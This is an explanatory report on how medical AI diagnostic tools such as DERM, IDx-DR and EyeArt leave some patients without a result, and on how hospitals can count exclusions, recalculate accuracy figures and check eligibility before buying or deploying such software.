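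A hospital should also ask a supplier to break down its percentage of unassessed cases by reason. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a commentary on DERM's results in two NHS settings, notes that the software assessed 10,925 of 14,500 cases. The original researchers cited exclusion criteria and technical issues for the other 24.7%, without a breakdown. Another hospital can't use this figure to predict how many of its own cases would go unassessed, since better equipment might reduce technical failures but not exclusions such as moles on feet. The commentary also raises the possibility that the unassessed cases were the ambiguous ones, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

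Some eligible lesions also get no result. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions that went through DERM at an NHS trust in North West England. Staff had already removed ineligible lesions, using a local list that also ruled out patients with four or more lesions. DERM still could not analyse the images of 208 lesions (17%).

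274 of the 1,230 (22%) avoided an in-person appointment. DERM had suggested a diagnosis for 231 of these. The other 43 seem to have come from the group with unusable images. If so, a dermatologist cleared them without the software's help. If a quarter of the trust's referrals were ineligible, as in the NHS figures, the 274 would be about 17% of all referrals. A dermatologist also reviewed 519 cases remotely, including every proposed discharge, so avoiding those appointments took some specialist time.

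### Counting from local records

A hospital can get a first estimate of how many patients a device would exclude, without installing it, by applying the exclusion list to consecutive referrals, preferably from several months. The referrals must include patients whom staff would normally divert early, because they are part of the demand. A patient who meets two criteria counts once in the total, although it helps to note both reasons.

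Equipment is the quickest thing to check and can exclude the most patients. In a Swiss screening programme, one site used an X-ray machine that was incompatible with the software until September 2023. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), this excluded 4,256 of 28,016 examinations, or 15%. Other technical problems and incomplete sets of images excluded only 485. Most of these exclusions could have been predicted by checking the supplier's list of compatible machines.

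Some exclusions are easy to find in a database. Goldring and colleagues counted images for 39,890 people in a British mammography collection and found that 3,028 (7.6%) had more or fewer than four. Of these, 734 had fewer, for reasons such as a mastectomy or refusing to continue because the compression hurt. The other 2,294 had more, often because a radiographer had repeated a poor image or needed several to cover a large breast. If the manufacturer allows it, staff could pick out four suitable images by hand for some of these women, which would reduce the share excluded but take staff time.

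Implants are harder to count. Goldring and colleagues found that 6.5% of people in the collection had an implant or another medical device that made bright areas in the image. Only 40.9% of those images carried the tag that marks a breast implant. Some were rightly untagged because they showed other devices, such as pacemakers. The collection also contains more cancers than ordinary screening would, so it probably includes more of the metal clips that mark a biopsy. But Goldring and colleagues warn that hospitals do not fill in the tag consistently, so a search that relies on it will probably undercount implants.

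Someone has to check a sample for any exclusion criterion that the records don't show reliably. A dermatology nurse could go through 400 consecutive referral photographs and count the lesions that hair, tattoos or ulceration would rule out. If 80 are ruled out, the estimated exclusion rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 24%. If the device halves the work for eligible patients, it would then reduce the total work by 38% to 42%, which is precise enough to decide whether to buy it. A sample of this size is much too small to show whether the device excludes one small group of patients more often than another.

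### What a trial run adds

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the software on current patients, but nobody acts on the output. The hospital can use the trial to find out how many new photographs the software will reject and how often the connection will fail, which it cannot learn from old records.

Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 London screening sites. Their analysis included 9,266 of 10,878 cases (85%), compared with 90.5% to 94.4% of women at the five services in their study of old records. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some women opted out of the trial, which also had its own criteria. The trial also revealed a problem that counting exclusions would have missed. The team had set the operating point using images from 2016, and on new images the software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% flagged by the first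 human readers. After about two weeks the team chose a less sensitive setting. Had the software been in real use, many of those flags would have gone to arbitration and reduced the saving.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested Mia, a different breast screening product, in the live NHS service in Aberdeen. Of 17,421 women who attended, 93 opted out and the researchers removed 175 technical recalls. An old coding error then logged out the radiographers' sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and 4,992 women's images never reached the software. Of the women whose images did, 1,260 (10.4%) fell under Mia's exclusion criteria. The final analysis covered 10,889 women, or 63% of those who came.

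The researchers estimated that their main way of using Mia could cut human reads by up to 31%, but they acknowledge that the gains would look smaller across all women. Counting the women whom Mia excluded reduces the saving to about 28%. If the coding error had not been corrected, the saving would have been about 19% of the reads for everyone who attended. The error affected women more or less at random, since cancer detection and recall rates were similar in women whose images went missing and those whose images arrived. Exclusions that depend on the patient's body are less likely to be random.

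### Karlsburg: a third of patients without a result

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Between February 2020 and November 2021 they enrolled all inpatients with diabetes except those who declined, so the 875 people they analysed ranged in age from 8 to 92. Many would be excluded under the US instructions, including about 100 who had had laser treatment in at least one eye. Staff took two photographs of each eye without dilating the pupils. An ophthalmologist later examined nearly everyone using dilating drops, and the researchers compared those diagnoses with the software's.

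| Outcome | Patients | Share | Mean age | Mean pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave a result | 555 | 63.4% | 46.4 | 4.28 mm |
| Software could not analyse the images | 228 | 26.1% | 61.0 | 3.49 mm |
| Staff could not obtain the images | 92 | 10.5% | 63.9 | 2.65 mm |

The version in Karlsburg graded retinopathy as none, mild, moderate or severe, and it put 403 patients in the lowest two grades. If a clinic referred only people with moderate or severe disease, those 403 would be spared an eye appointment. They make up 73% of the patients with a result but only 46% of all 875. More people would need an appointment because they had no result (320) than because the software had found moderate or severe disease (152).

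Patients with small pupils were much less likely to get a result. The researchers measured pupils in only 141 patients, and just 32% of those whose narrower pupil was under 3 mm across got a result. Where a cataract obscured the view of the eye, the software could not analyse the images of 61% of patients for the right eye and 60% for the left. Macular oedema caused problems earlier, when staff were taking the images. They failed to get a full set from half of the patients with swelling in the left eye and 38% of those with it in the right. Each of these groups had only 16 to 21 people. The researchers also looked at one factor at a time, and since older people tend to have both smaller pupils and more cataracts, the results don't show how much each contributes.

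The share of patients without usable images also depended on who took the photographs. One nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of 474 patients and another from 3.3% of 212. A medical student got images from all 86 patients, though the software could not analyse 25 of them. The student's share of unusable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but after a break of 196 days it was 18.8%. A hospital that runs a two-day trial with new staff will therefore overestimate its exclusions, and one that uses the supplier's photographer will probably underestimate them.

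Among patients with a result, sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4%. When Hunfeld and colleagues also counted patients with no image or no analysis, all the sensitivity and specificity values fell. Other counts in the study imply that sensitivity for severe disease fell to 50% at most. The software underrated two severe cases, so a sensitivity of 94.4% means it correctly identified 34 of 36. But the ophthalmologists found severe disease in the right eyes of 68 patients, so at least 68 patients had it, and at least 32 of them got no result. Whether the patients the software did not identify get treatment depends on the human pathway, so pathway sensitivity counts the device and the clinicians together.

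These numbers are probably worse than a well-run clinic would see. The researchers did not let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected, partly to imitate a busy practice, and they avoided dilating drops because these can occasionally set off acute glaucoma. Digital Diagnostics recommends both retesting and dilation. For 47 patients, staff used a second type of camera, made by Zeiss, which the US label does not allow, and they failed to get images from 40% of them. Without those 47, the share with no image falls from 10.5% to about 9%. Inpatients at a diabetes hospital are also likely to have worse eyes than people who visit a family doctor. The Karlsburg figure of 37% without a result is therefore a poor forecast for primary care, but there is little reason to think that the pattern of who goes without a result would reverse.

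### Excluded patients are often sicker

Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based camera and its software on general outpatients in Monrovia, Liberia. They reported accuracy for 1,198 people with at least one eye that human graders could read. Another 159 had no gradable eye. Known diabetes was four times as common in this second group (17.6% against 4.3%). Of the 80 people who knew they had diabetes, the group the test was meant for, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye.

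Age explains some of this, since the people with no gradable eye were about eight years older on average. But the comparison also leaves out 232 adults whom the researchers had removed earlier because an eye condition prevented a good enough image. Of these, 198 had a dense cataract. Adding the 232 back raises the share of adults without a usable photograph from 11.7% to 24.6%. The removal of people with the worst cataracts before the comparison also explains its odd finding that cataract is no more common among people with no gradable eye (5.7%) than among the rest (5.9%).

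Leaving out ungradable patients can hide disease. Sam and colleagues reported that 8 of 80 people with known diabetes (10%) had retinopathy needing referral. All eight were among the 52 people with gradable photographs, so the rate in that group was 15%. If the disease were as common among the other 28, about four of them would also have needed referral. The eye clinic later found retinopathy needing referral in one person whose photographs had been ungradable, but fewer than a third of the people referred there attended.

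Diabetes can reduce the quality of retinal photographs. In *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ophthalmologists, without AI, graded 1,328 images from rural clinics in Taiwan, taken without dilating drops. After adjustment for age and other factors, the odds of a poor image were 3.01 times as high for people with diabetes and 2.29 times as high for people with cataract. Chan and colleagues explain that diabetes can damage the nerves that widen the pupil in the dark, so less light gets in. They also cite an earlier finding by Scanlon and colleagues that the likelihood of an ungradable image rose by 2.6% with each year since the diagnosis of diabetes, regardless of age. People who have had diabetes longest are also the most likely to have retinopathy.

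In Taiwan, the largest effect came from artificial lenses. The odds of a poor photograph were 4.06 times as high in people who had them. If 20% of photographs were poor in people without a lens implant, about 50% would be poor in similar people with one. This is surprising, since the artificial lens is clear, but the researchers suspect that it reflects the camera's flash. They did not photograph the same eyes before and after surgery, so a patient's photograph may still have been better than it would have been with the cataract. Even so, a clinic should expect more failures among people with artificial lenses, at least when their pupils are not dilated.

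In breast screening, by contrast, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between included and excluded women in age, ethnicity, deprivation or screening outcome. One likely reason is that most of the exclusion criteria concern the number and quality of the images, which are less closely related to cancer than a clouded lens or a small pupil is to diabetes. However, the comparison treats all excluded women as one group, and women who have had a mastectomy could differ from women whose radiographer took an extra image.

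### When exclusion falls on some groups more than others

DERM cannot assess lesions on the palms and soles. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely than others to have lesions there, and that these lesions have a higher risk of cancer. If DERM gives most patients a quick answer, people from these groups will get one less often. The overall share of patients excluded won't show this difference because, as stakeholders told NICE, fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from these groups.

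There is a good case that the exclusion helps them and that patients with eligible moles get the lesser service. Patients with lesions on the palms and soles typically go directly to a dermatologist, the kind of assessment that the lay members of NICE's committee said they preferred for any suspicious lesion. The woman with the mole on her sole sees someone who can feel it and look at the rest of her skin, and she runs no risk of a false "benign" from DERM.

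That depends on how long she waits. If DERM clears eligible patients within two days and the dermatologist's next free appointment is in the same week, she waits at most a few days longer than they do. If the appointment is two months away, a group with riskier lesions waits much longer for an answer. Skin Analytics told NICE that GPs and other referrers wrongly send a third of high-risk skin cancers down routine pathways, where patients may wait up to 12 months, and that people from Black and Asian groups end up there more often than white people. The company has an interest in making this point, since it sells the alternative. But if it is right, some of these patients never reach the urgent pathway, so they don't benefit from the promised direct specialist review.

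In breast screening, a rule that excludes women who don't have exactly four images could exclude poorer women more often. Goldring and colleagues note that very large breasts may need extra images, that breast size is associated with obesity, and that obesity is associated with deprivation. Warren and colleagues' comparison suggests that the rule did not noticeably have this effect in London, where 8.7% of women were ineligible overall. A service elsewhere could check its own records by comparing the postcodes of eligible and ineligible women.

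To judge fairness, a service needs to know what share of each group is excluded and how long those excluded patients wait for a clinician's answer. Few hospitals will have enough patients to measure this alone. Among the 1,230 lesions that Earnshaw and colleagues followed, 16 belonged to patients recorded as Asian and 4 to patients recorded as African, while 195 had no usable ethnicity record. With the two groups' 20 lesions combined, one extra exclusion raises the exclusion rate by five percentage points. To tell a real difference from chance, hospitals that use the same device would have to record ethnicity and exclusion reasons in the same way and pool their counts.

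## Reading accuracy figures when some patients get no result

The two sensitivities for severe retinopathy at Karlsburg, 94.4% and at most 50%, can both be correct because the first covers only patients with a result and the second covers all patients. A hospital comparing two products has to check that both suppliers' figures cover the same group.

### Three ways to count a missing result

When calculating accuracy, researchers can drop patients without a result, count them as positive, or count them as negative. In an invented example, 1,000 people come for eye screening and the software reads the photographs of 800. Of these, 80 have the disease, and the software flags 72 of them. It clears 576 of the 720 who are healthy. The other 200 people get no result, and 40 of them have the disease.

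| Treatment of the 200 | Sensitivity | Specificity | People counted as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72 of 80 (90%) | 576 of 720 (80%) | 216 |
| Count them as positive | 112 of 120 (93.3%) | 576 of 880 (65.5%) | 416 |
| Count them as negative | 72 of 120 (60%) | 736 of 880 (83.6%) | 216 |

Leaving out the 200 patients who got no result shows how well the software reads the photographs it accepts. That helps a doctor decide how far to trust a negative result, but it doesn't reflect how any clinic works, since a clinic still has to do something with those patients. The nearest equivalent is a service that screens them another way and publishes separate figures for that method.

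Counting patients without a result as positive matches the practice of a clinic that refers all of them. Sensitivity rises because all 40 diseased people in the group count as found. Specificity falls because the 160 healthy people count as false positives, and they now need an eye appointment. Under this rule, a device that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so sensitivity means little without specificity.

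Counting patients who get no result as negative matches what happens in a clinic that tells them to come back in a year. Sensitivity drops to 60%, while specificity looks better than it should because 160 people count as correctly cleared although nobody has assessed them.

Counting ungradable images as positive can greatly reduce specificity, even when humans read the photographs. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* used this rule for two doctors who graded images from a hand-held camera. Their specificity was 70.4% and 76.2% without dilating drops, and 89.2% and 91.5% with them. Each doctor's sensitivity changed by less than four percentage points.

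### Pathway sensitivity

Counting missing results as positive assumes that all these patients see a clinician who misses nothing. Counting them as negative assumes that none of them do. Most services will fall somewhere in between, and a formula for pathway sensitivity shows where:

[c·p1·s + (1−c)·p2·a·h] / [c·p1 + (1−c)·p2]

Here c is coverage, the share of all presenting patients who get an answer from the device. Disease prevalence is p1 among those patients and p2 among the rest, the unreadable patients. The device's sensitivity is s. The share of unreadable patients who attend the human pathway is a, and that pathway's sensitivity is h. The denominator is the share of all patients who have the disease, and the numerator is the share who have it and are found.

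In the example above, c is 0.8, p1 is 10%, p2 is 20% and s is 90%. If clinicians find every case they see, h is 100%. Out of 1,000 patients, 120 have the disease and the device finds 72. If all the unreadable patients attend, clinicians find the 40 cases among them, and pathway sensitivity is 112 out of 120, or 93.3%. If half attend, sensitivity is 76.7%, and if none do, it is 60%.

The device is the same in all three cases. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 95% would find four more people, while raising attendance from half to three-quarters would find ten more.

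The least certain number is usually p2, because the photographs that would normally reveal the disease are unreadable. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 356 had retinopathy, 2,198 had none, and 1,013 still had no gradable image. The rate was 10% if none of the last group had retinopathy and 38% if all of them did.

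Some evidence suggests that p2 may be no higher than p1 for the most serious disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* used the medical records of 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had a dilated eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. Proliferative retinopathy appeared in 2.6% of the records and macular oedema in 2.9%, and the researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in other patients. However, another 24% had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no severity recorded, and the study did not include patients who never went for the examination.

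A hospital can deal with this uncertainty by trying several values. The table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Prevalence in unreadable patients (p2) | All attend | Half attend | None attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| 20% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% |

If everyone attends, p2 hardly matters. If attendance is poor, it matters a great deal.

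Setting h at 100% is generous. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly found an average of 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a detailed photographic standard identified. The company selling the software funded their trial and so had an interest in the comparison. Even with h at 73%, the highest of the three figures, pathway sensitivity in the example would be 84.3% with full attendance, instead of 93.3%.

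The formula also counts a patient as found once the device flags them, whether or not they go to the eye clinic. To estimate how many people with the disease a specialist diagnoses, a hospital also has to account for flagged patients who miss their appointments. If half of the flagged patients and half of the unreadable ones attend, specialists see 56 of the 120, or 46.7%.

### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

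Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care sites for the trial that led to LumineticsCore's authorisation under its old name, and 892 completed the procedures. Certified photographers took wider images and scans of each participant's eyes, in addition to the photographs taken for the software. A reading centre graded the wider images and scans without seeing the software's output.

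The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 people. Of the other 852, the software returned "insufficient image quality" for 33, which left 819 for the main analysis. The trial's figure of 96.1% with sufficient image quality is 819 divided by 852.

A clinic should expect to get results for a smaller share of its patients than the trial did. The trial excluded people with visual symptoms or previous retinal treatment. Staff could also make three attempts, dilate the pupils and make three more, and 23.6% of participants needed the dilating drops. A clinic that never dilates pupils should expect results for closer to three-quarters of similar patients.

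The trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). These are estimates from a statistical model. The specificity includes a correction because the researchers had sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through, to find enough cases of retinopathy. The raw counts, with the 33 added as a third row, were:

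| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Dropping the bottom row gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Counting it as positive gives 88.0% and 86.3%, and counting it as negative gives 83.2% and 89.9%. The differences are small because the row contains only 33 people. The researchers called the 30% prevalence in this group comparable to the 24% in the main analysis, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%.

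Abràmoff and colleagues also published a worst case, in which sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. It assumes that the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade. It leaves out the 33 people without a software result, including the ten who had the disease, so these figures are not lower limits that allow for every missing result.

The trial could still establish that those ten had the disease because it also gave everyone a separate eye examination. A study without one cannot measure p2.

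### Eight systems on the same NHS photographs

In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They compared eight commercial systems on photographs from 201,438 screening visits in the diabetic eye screening programme in north-east London. They had invited 25 manufacturers, and Digital Diagnostics was among those that did not take part.

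The researchers counted "not assessable" results and technical failures as positive. This suits their intended use, in which the software clears low-risk patients and human graders look at everyone else. A person would then find out why the software had failed, and a patient with a cataract could be examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

Sensitivity for retinopathy or macular disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The systems also flagged between 13.5% and 69.5% of visits without such disease. The main tables count visits where a system wrongly suspected disease together with visits it failed to analyse, so a buyer cannot tell from them which explains a high rate. Better photographs might reduce the failed analyses but would help less if the system's cut-off is too sensitive.

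The human graders were also unable to grade images from 5,622 visits (2.8%), a figure obtained by subtracting the graded visits from the total. The headline sensitivities omit these visits, but Rudnicka and colleagues also published sensitivities that treat them as cases the software should flag. Comparing the two sets gives a rough estimate of how many of the 5,622 visits each system flagged, either as diseased or as not assessable.

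| System | Sensitivity without human-ungradable visits | Sensitivity with them | Share of the 5,622 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | About 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | About 84% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | About 56% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | About 36% |

MONA therefore gave a negative result for about 3,600 visits at which human graders could not judge the images. If the software decided who needed human grading, nobody would look at those photographs. Some of these negative results may be right, since software can sometimes read an image that a person cannot. But the humans graded the same photographs as the software, so the comparison cannot show how many of these patients had retinopathy.

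Adding the human-ungradable visits lowers MONA's sensitivity most in older people. It falls from 76.2% to 59.1% in those aged 75 or over, but only from 90.2% to 87.4% in those under 30. A hospital with many elderly patients should ask for the figures by age.

### The EyeArt studies

Pooling many studies does not solve the problem if they handle missing results differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of EyeArt for Fundus-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 studies with 162,695 examinations. EyeArt's pooled sensitivity was 95% (92% to 97%) and its specificity was 81% (74% to 87%). Wang and colleagues warn that the studies reported and handled ungradable images inconsistently.

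According to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*, a news report on the analysis, the studies had no standard definition of an ungradable image and often did not explain how the software processed such images. The report adds that this probably contributed to the variation in specificity. That is plausible, because counting missing results as positive instead of dropping them lowers specificity even if the software performs identically. The 81% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many healthy people a particular clinic would refer. Accuracy was consistent in a subgroup analysis by image gradability, which is reassuring, but the analysis depends on the quality of the studies' reporting.

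Studies of EyeArt differ in how they handle poor images. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* began with 107,001 screening visits. The researchers excluded 5,291 (4.9%) because the images were too poor for a reference grade. EyeArt could not assess 910 (0.9%) of the remaining visits, which the researchers counted as referrals. The 0.9% failure rate therefore leaves out visits with images that human graders could not grade.

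By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded 26 of the 999 eyes that had a reference grade because EyeArt could not grade them. It also counted eyes, while the larger study counted visits. The difference matters because a patient may need two readable eyes to get a result. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, EyeArt reported both eyes as ungradable if either one was. To avoid this, the researchers submitted the images of one eye twice, as if they showed both. If 10% of eyes are unreadable, between 10% and 20% of patients will have at least one unreadable eye, depending on how often both eyes are affected.

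### Removing difficult cases or keeping them

Researchers can also affect the accuracy figures before the software runs, by choosing which images to test. Two studies from 2026, both with authors employed by the manufacturer, made opposite choices.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether VUNO's software could replace one of two people who read retinal photographs. They began with 6,904 images from a Korean hospital. For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, they removed 95 images showing atrophy (wasting of the tissue), because these fell outside their definition of the disease and the available labels did not reliably show what had caused the atrophy. They also removed borderline images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify: 131 for macular degeneration,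 47 for diabetic retinopathy and 23 for blocked retinal veins.

Leaving these images out was reasonable, because nobody can score an answer without knowing the correct one. Human graders chose the exclusions without seeing the software's output, and the comparison between two human readers left out the same images. But a clinic will still get photographs with atrophy or borderline signs. On its own, the software found 882 of 949 images with macular degeneration, a sensitivity of 92.9%. If all 131 borderline images had shown the disease and the software had missed every one, its sensitivity would have been 81.7%. That is very unlikely, but the true figure for a clinic's mix of images could be noticeably below 92.9%.

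In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues (2026) tested Rayvolve, software that looks for fractures and chest disease, on 21,581 X-rays from 20 countries. They excluded X-rays of the skull, face and teeth, which the software does not support, but kept images that were too dark or too light, images of patients who had turned, and images with tubes or implants in view. When two readers disagreed about a finding, a third decided, so borderline cases stayed in the test.

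Sensitivity for the 18 findings ranged from 94.5% to 98.8% and specificity from 84.6% to 96.1%. These figures reflect ordinary hospital work better than figures from a cleaned dataset would, but they do not show that Rayvolve works in patients with implants. The planned subgroup analyses covered sex, age, country and body region, but not implants or image quality. If 2% of the patients with a fracture had an implant and the software missed all of their fractures, overall sensitivity would fall by only about two percentage points.

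Rayvolve can also return a result of "doubt", which Sultan and colleagues counted as positive. They acknowledge that this raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A hospital where staff tended to ignore "doubt" results would miss more cases than the published sensitivity implies.

### What authors should report

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of how accurately AI makes diagnoses. It adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier guideline, STARD 2015 (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). STARD 2015, as published by the EQUATOR Network, already covered indeterminate results, missing data and a diagram of how participants moved through the study.

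In *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the eligibility item now covers exclusions "at both participant level and data level", listed in the order the researchers applied them. Authors should therefore list patients excluded for their age separately from photographs excluded for blur. They should also explain how they handled indeterminate and missing results, and state whether the distribution of the target disease in their data matches its distribution among the intended patients.

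CONSORT-AI is a similar reporting guideline for clinical trials in which patients' care involves AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, it adds fourteen items to the standard checklist for trials, including how input data were handled and how errors were analysed. Trial authors should say how they assessed and dealt with missing or poor-quality inputs.

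Both guidelines concern reporting, so a study can drop a fifth of its patients and still comply fully if it says so. Sultan and colleagues followed STARD-AI as far as they could but left out the participant diagram, which they considered inapplicable or unfeasible given how their data were structured. Without the diagram, readers cannot check whether any X-rays dropped out between collection and analysis.

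### What a buyer should request

The most useful thing to request is a table like the one for the IDx-DR trial, with a row for "no result" and columns for disease present and absent. From its six counts, a hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity by all three methods without relying on the supplier's choice. It should also ask for:

- the number of patients who came, and the number lost at each stage, with the reason
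- the share who got a result at the first attempt, after repeat photographs, and after dilating drops
- how the researchers established whether patients without a result had the disease, and how many they never examined
- results per patient as well as per eye, lesion or image
- how the study counted "uncertain" or "doubt", and any borderline cases removed before the test
- the six counts for older patients and for any other group likely to have poor images

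A supplier cannot provide a or h because they depend on the hospital's appointments and clinicians. The hospital can estimate both from its records and combine them in the formula with the supplier's figures.

Suppose one product has a sensitivity of 95% and gives a result for 75% of patients, while another has a sensitivity of 90% and gives a result for 95%. Assume that prevalence is the same in patients with and without a result, that half of those without one attend the human pathway, and that clinicians there miss nothing. The pathway sensitivity is then 83.8% with the first product and 88.0% with the second, so the hospital would find more disease with the second product even though its reported sensitivity is lower.

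## Checking eligibility before the software runs

A supplier's accuracy figures no longer apply when clinics use the software on patients outside its intended use. With DERM, excluding these patients takes staff as well as software. The table compares what a clinic has to rule out with the automatic tests that Skin Analytics describes in its instructions for version 5.0.

| What the clinic must rule out | Automatic test in DERM? | Where the answer is |
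|---|---|---|
| Not skin, wrong type of image, too dark, too blurred | Yes | In the image |
| Patient under 18 | None described | Date of birth |
| Earlier biopsy, or treatment that someone is monitoring | None described | The patient, the referral letter, old pathology reports |
| Palm, sole, nail, eye or mucosa | None described | The body site |
| Ulceration, or a scar, tattoo or hair over the lesion | None described | The skin itself |
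| Pen mark, sticker, ruler or immersion fluid | None described | The photographer |
| Wrong patient or wrong lesion | None described | The referral letter and the patient |
| Unapproved phone or dermoscope | None described | The equipment |

DERM uses only the images, so it would label a 16-year-old's mole just as it would an adult's. An earlier biopsy is harder to detect because the scar can be faint, and even a careful photographer may miss it unless someone asks the patient.

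The clinic's own system may hold the patient's date of birth and can do some of the eligibility checks. Skin Analytics explains that this system, not DERM, controls whether a clinic may submit ordinary photographs without a dermoscopic image. The system could also refuse patients under 18. A clinic should check for such a rule by trying to submit a test patient aged 17.

### The manual check, step by step

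The first eligibility check often happens before the patient is photographed. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) describes two routes to the "photography hub", the clinic where staff take the pictures. In one, a GP sees the patient and makes an urgent referral. In the other, GP practice staff send patients who meet the inclusion criteria straight to the hub, so the first person to check the criteria may not have examined the patient's skin.

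The next check is a questionnaire. The *CWFT Case Study* reports that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital texts patients a link to questions about their medical history, and that staff confirm the answers at the hub. Royal Devon University Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust's leaflet *Skin Analytics AI pathway* tells patients that a health professional will go through the questionnaire with them before taking photographs, and that they may have to remove clothing, make-up or jewellery. Asking twice is useful because a patient at home can look up the date of a biopsy, and a photographer can see a scar that the patient has forgotten.

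According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, hub staff are typically healthcare assistants, nurses or medical photographers. One provider that NHS England interviewed used medical photographers, and another had trained two healthcare assistants. NICE says hub staff are trained to capture suitable images. Clinics should also train them to judge whether a crusted mole counts as "ulcerated", which is a different skill.

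A short set of questions can cover most of DERM's list. The wording below is one possibility.

| Question | When to ask it | Do not submit the image if |
|---|---|---|
| What is the patient's date of birth? | At booking | The patient is under 18 |
| Has anyone ever cut, shaved or taken a sample from this spot? | In the questionnaire and again at the hub | Yes, or the patient does not know |
| Is this the spot that the GP was worried about? | At the hub, with the referral letter open | No, or nobody can tell |
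| Where on the body is it? | At the hub, with the skin in view | It is on an excluded site |
| Is it open, bleeding or partly hidden? | At the hub, before attaching the dermoscope | Yes, or staff disagree |

These questions have to be answered before the photograph goes to DERM, because the software assesses every imaged lesion immediately, according to NHS England. The order is easy to get wrong because staff also photograph excluded patients. Those pictures go to a dermatologist for remote review, which saves a second appointment. The photographer therefore uses the same room, and perhaps the same phone, whether or not DERM is allowed to analyse the picture. The system should require the eligibility answers before it shows the submit button.

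Each question needs its own field with the options "yes", "no" and "don't know". Staff can easily tick a single "patient eligible" box out of habit, and nobody can later tell which question they skipped. The record should also include the name of the person who answered, the time, and the version of the exclusion list in force that day.

When patients use DERM as a self-check, no hub worker is present to ask the eligibility questions. The questions then have to appear on the patient's screen, with pictures of the excluded body sites, and patients who answer "don't know" should be directed to a clinician.

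### How two NHS trusts applied the exclusions

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff checked eligibility in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. A commentary on the study has the same title. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The device, DERM, has changed since the study, which is therefore useful here mainly as a record of how staff applied the exclusion criteria.

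A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant took the pictures, recorded the medical history and consent, and decided whether each lesion was suitable. Patients could have up to three suspicious lesions, none larger than the 15 mm dermoscope lens. If DERM labelled all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient was eligible for discharge, but a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics first reviewed the case within 48 hours. A patient with any excluded lesion stayed on the urgent pathway, where a hospital dermatologist looked at the images.

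The study did not measure how often two staff members would make the same decision about the same lesion, but it contains some indirect evidence.

A routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of images with an unapproved dermoscope. Thomas and colleagues kept these images in their analysis and do not indicate that an automatic check had blocked any of them.

DERM also labelled two melanoma deposits beneath normal-looking skin as benign. A panel later judged that neither had been suitable for the service. But no item on the trusts' exclusion list plainly covers a lump under normal skin, so a photographer who followed the list exactly could have accepted both. This suggests a gap in the list as much as carelessness. A sensible extra question would be "Can you feel a lump under the skin?"

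The third clue comes from four lesions that were seen twice at the Birmingham service before July 2021 and proved to be cancer the second time. It seems that DERM assessed each lesion on one visit and staff excluded it on the other. The lesions may have changed between visits, for example by growing too large for the lens or being biopsied. Staff reading the criteria differently could also explain some of the difference. It is not possible to tell which explanation is right from only four lesions that were selected because they came back.

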